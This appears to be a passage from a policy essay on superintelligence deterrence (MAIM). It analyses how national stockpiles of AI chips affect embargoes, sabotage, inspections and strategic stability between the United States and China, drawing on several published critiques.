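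Either deadline could lead to war. Japan's leaders attacked in 1941 partly because their oil was running out, and a government that expected its rival to finish a superintelligence in a few weeks might feel similar pressure. The RAND critics add that a country which reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it. A target with a long-lasting reserve would therefore have good reason to prolong the talks.

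The two sides could reduce this problem by freezing the project while they negotiated. The target could keep its spare chips sealed and let inspectors count them, but it would also have to limit how it used its installed chips. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centres. They don't mention stored chips, but inspections that left out warehouses would miss the easiest way to expand a project quickly.

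A reserve may also make it harder to get inspectors in. MIRI finds MAIM circular because it relies on the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A chip embargo avoids this problem because the sender can impose it without knowing how far the project has got, then offer to lift it in return for inspections. A target that already has enough chips to finish has little reason to accept that offer.

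### What does a growing stockpile tell a rival?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is unusual in discussing chip stockpiling directly. In its hypothetical case, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American officials wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead. They activate plans for sabotage, and China may retaliate.

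Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival refused inspections and negotiations, ignored milder measures and hardened its project against attack, other states would have "ample confirmation" that it was belligerent. Their argument is about protection against sabotage. It is harder to extend to chip reserves, because a company that only wants to serve its customers also has good reason to prepare for sanctions.

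How much a state can learn about a rival's aims from its stockpile depends on how common it is to stockpile for innocent reasons. Suppose the state making the threat thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is trying to dominate the world with AI, and that a rival with this aim would certainly stockpile. If 80% of rivals without the aim would stockpile too, seeing a stockpile raises the state's estimate only to 12%. If 20% of them would, the estimate rises to 36%. Repeated American export controls have made Chinese firms more likely to stockpile whatever Beijing's aims are, so their purchases are now weaker evidence of its intentions.

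A secret reserve that belonged to one project and held more chips than the project was already using would be more alarming than spare chips spread among many cloud companies. It might also cross a red line of the kind MIRI proposes, because the owner could concentrate its chips in data centres at short notice.

A rival without a large chip stockpile may also be closer to superintelligence than it appears. AI Frontiers points out that DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. A country could make a breakthrough in algorithms without building any visible reserve of chips. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold in a rival's programme before it reaches superintelligence.

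The risk of misreading a rival's stockpile makes a state more likely to act early, but it would probably begin with an embargo, which would harm it less than launching an attack. The danger is greater if the state discovers the stockpile only after it is large enough to finish the project, when an embargo would no longer help.

### Can stored chips make up for sabotage?

A reserve doesn't protect the machines in use, but it can replace some of those that an attack destroys. MIRI uses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, to show how limited such damage can be. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack that destroyed 11% of a fleet of one million chips would destroy 110,000. In the example where the project adds 100,000 chips a month, replacing them would use about one month of its reserve.

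Sabotage would do more lasting harm during an embargo, because the target couldn't buy replacements. A stockpile would provide them until it ran out. But the target would still need working buildings, networks and power supplies for the new chips, and a missile strike might destroy all of these.

Spare chips don't help against many attacks. They can't repair a corrupted training run, replace a researcher, or restore trust in a model that may have been sabotaged. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States would no longer trust the model with military work.

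The reserve could itself be a target, since chips in one large warehouse would be easier to destroy than the same number spread over a dozen data centres. But stored chips are easier to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Stored chips give off no heat and take up much less space, so a government could conceal them until it needed them.

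In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that a partial defence may achieve little because the attacker can target whichever weak point remains. A chip reserve removes one weak point, but a government that built one and neglected its computer security might only redirect the attack there.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would make a country give up superintelligence. If a rival sabotages the project, the country loses it, much as it would by stopping voluntarily, but continuing gives it some chance of success.

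This objection can be put into numbers. Let *W* be what success is worth to the target, *p* the chance that the sender stops the project, and *k* the other costs of going ahead, such as wasted investment and damage from a wider conflict. The target gives up only if

*k* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If the sender has an 80% chance of stopping the project, the target's other losses, *k*, must exceed 20% of *W* to deter it. If a chip reserve reduces that chance to 30%, *k* must exceed 70% of *W*. An embargo that threatens only the project adds little to *k*, so it is a weak deterrent even without a reserve, and a reserve weakens it further.

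MIRI agrees that delay alone is unlikely to deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. But it adds that cautious leaders might not risk an enormous investment on a project that would probably fail. A stockpile would make the project more attractive to these leaders too, because it improves the project's odds of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if the project goes ahead. A threat aimed specifically at recursion could persuade developers to choose a less dangerous method. It could also make them spend money on protection instead of research.

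Their second point applies well to chip reserves, although they don't make the connection. A project that keeps 1.2 million of its 2.2 million chips in storage is using less than half of its computing power, so the threat of an embargo has slowed it before anyone imposes one. The effect disappears if the developer can use the reserve for other work, such as serving customers, and move it to the project in an emergency. A country with a large cloud industry could do this more easily than one with only a secret laboratory.

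### Is a resilient project less dangerous?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to launch one. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, they should make their AI industries and societies resilient, partly by hiding, dispersing and duplicating important facilities.

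*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on Cold War experience. The strategy aims to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing for new AI-enabled military threats. It neither tries to win the race to advanced AI nor restricts the pace of progress.

None of these proposals deals specifically with a stock of spare chips. Such a stock seems to fit them, since a country that can survive an embargo or replace damaged machines gives its rival less to gain by acting first. Mueller observes that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others, but also warns that a country can't both maximise its protection and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable.

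Unlike thicker walls or better cyber defences, spare chips also give a project's owner a way to expand it. How threatening they look to a rival depends largely on how many there are. If a project with a million chips held only enough spares to replace five years of failures, installing them all at once would increase its computing power by at most 15%. A reserve of three million would let it quadruple its computing power. A rival could reasonably accept the smaller reserve as insurance but fear the larger one as preparation for a sudden bid for dominance.

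Supporters of MAIM would probably want small reserves. Hendrycks and Khoja ask countries to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should also favour weaker cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and don't need to use missiles. By the same reasoning, MAIM's supporters should prefer projects that an embargo can slow down.

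A Chinese chip stockpile could, however, make China less likely to attack an American project. Delaney and Mueller both think China might let the United States lead and then catch up quickly, partly by stealing its research. Delaney's main doubt about this plan is that China might lack the chips to compete even if it had the same models. A stockpile would reduce that shortage. If Chinese leaders believed they could catch up within months, they would have less reason to risk a war to stop the Americans. The stockpile might also worry American leaders, who would see their lead as less secure.

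The disagreement over resilience stems largely from different expectations about how suddenly superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance gives one country total dominance. A government would then rarely need an emergency embargo, and a rival's reserve would do little harm. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion could quickly produce an overwhelming lead. If they are right, a reserve that lasts through the recursion removes one of the few nonviolent ways to interrupt it.
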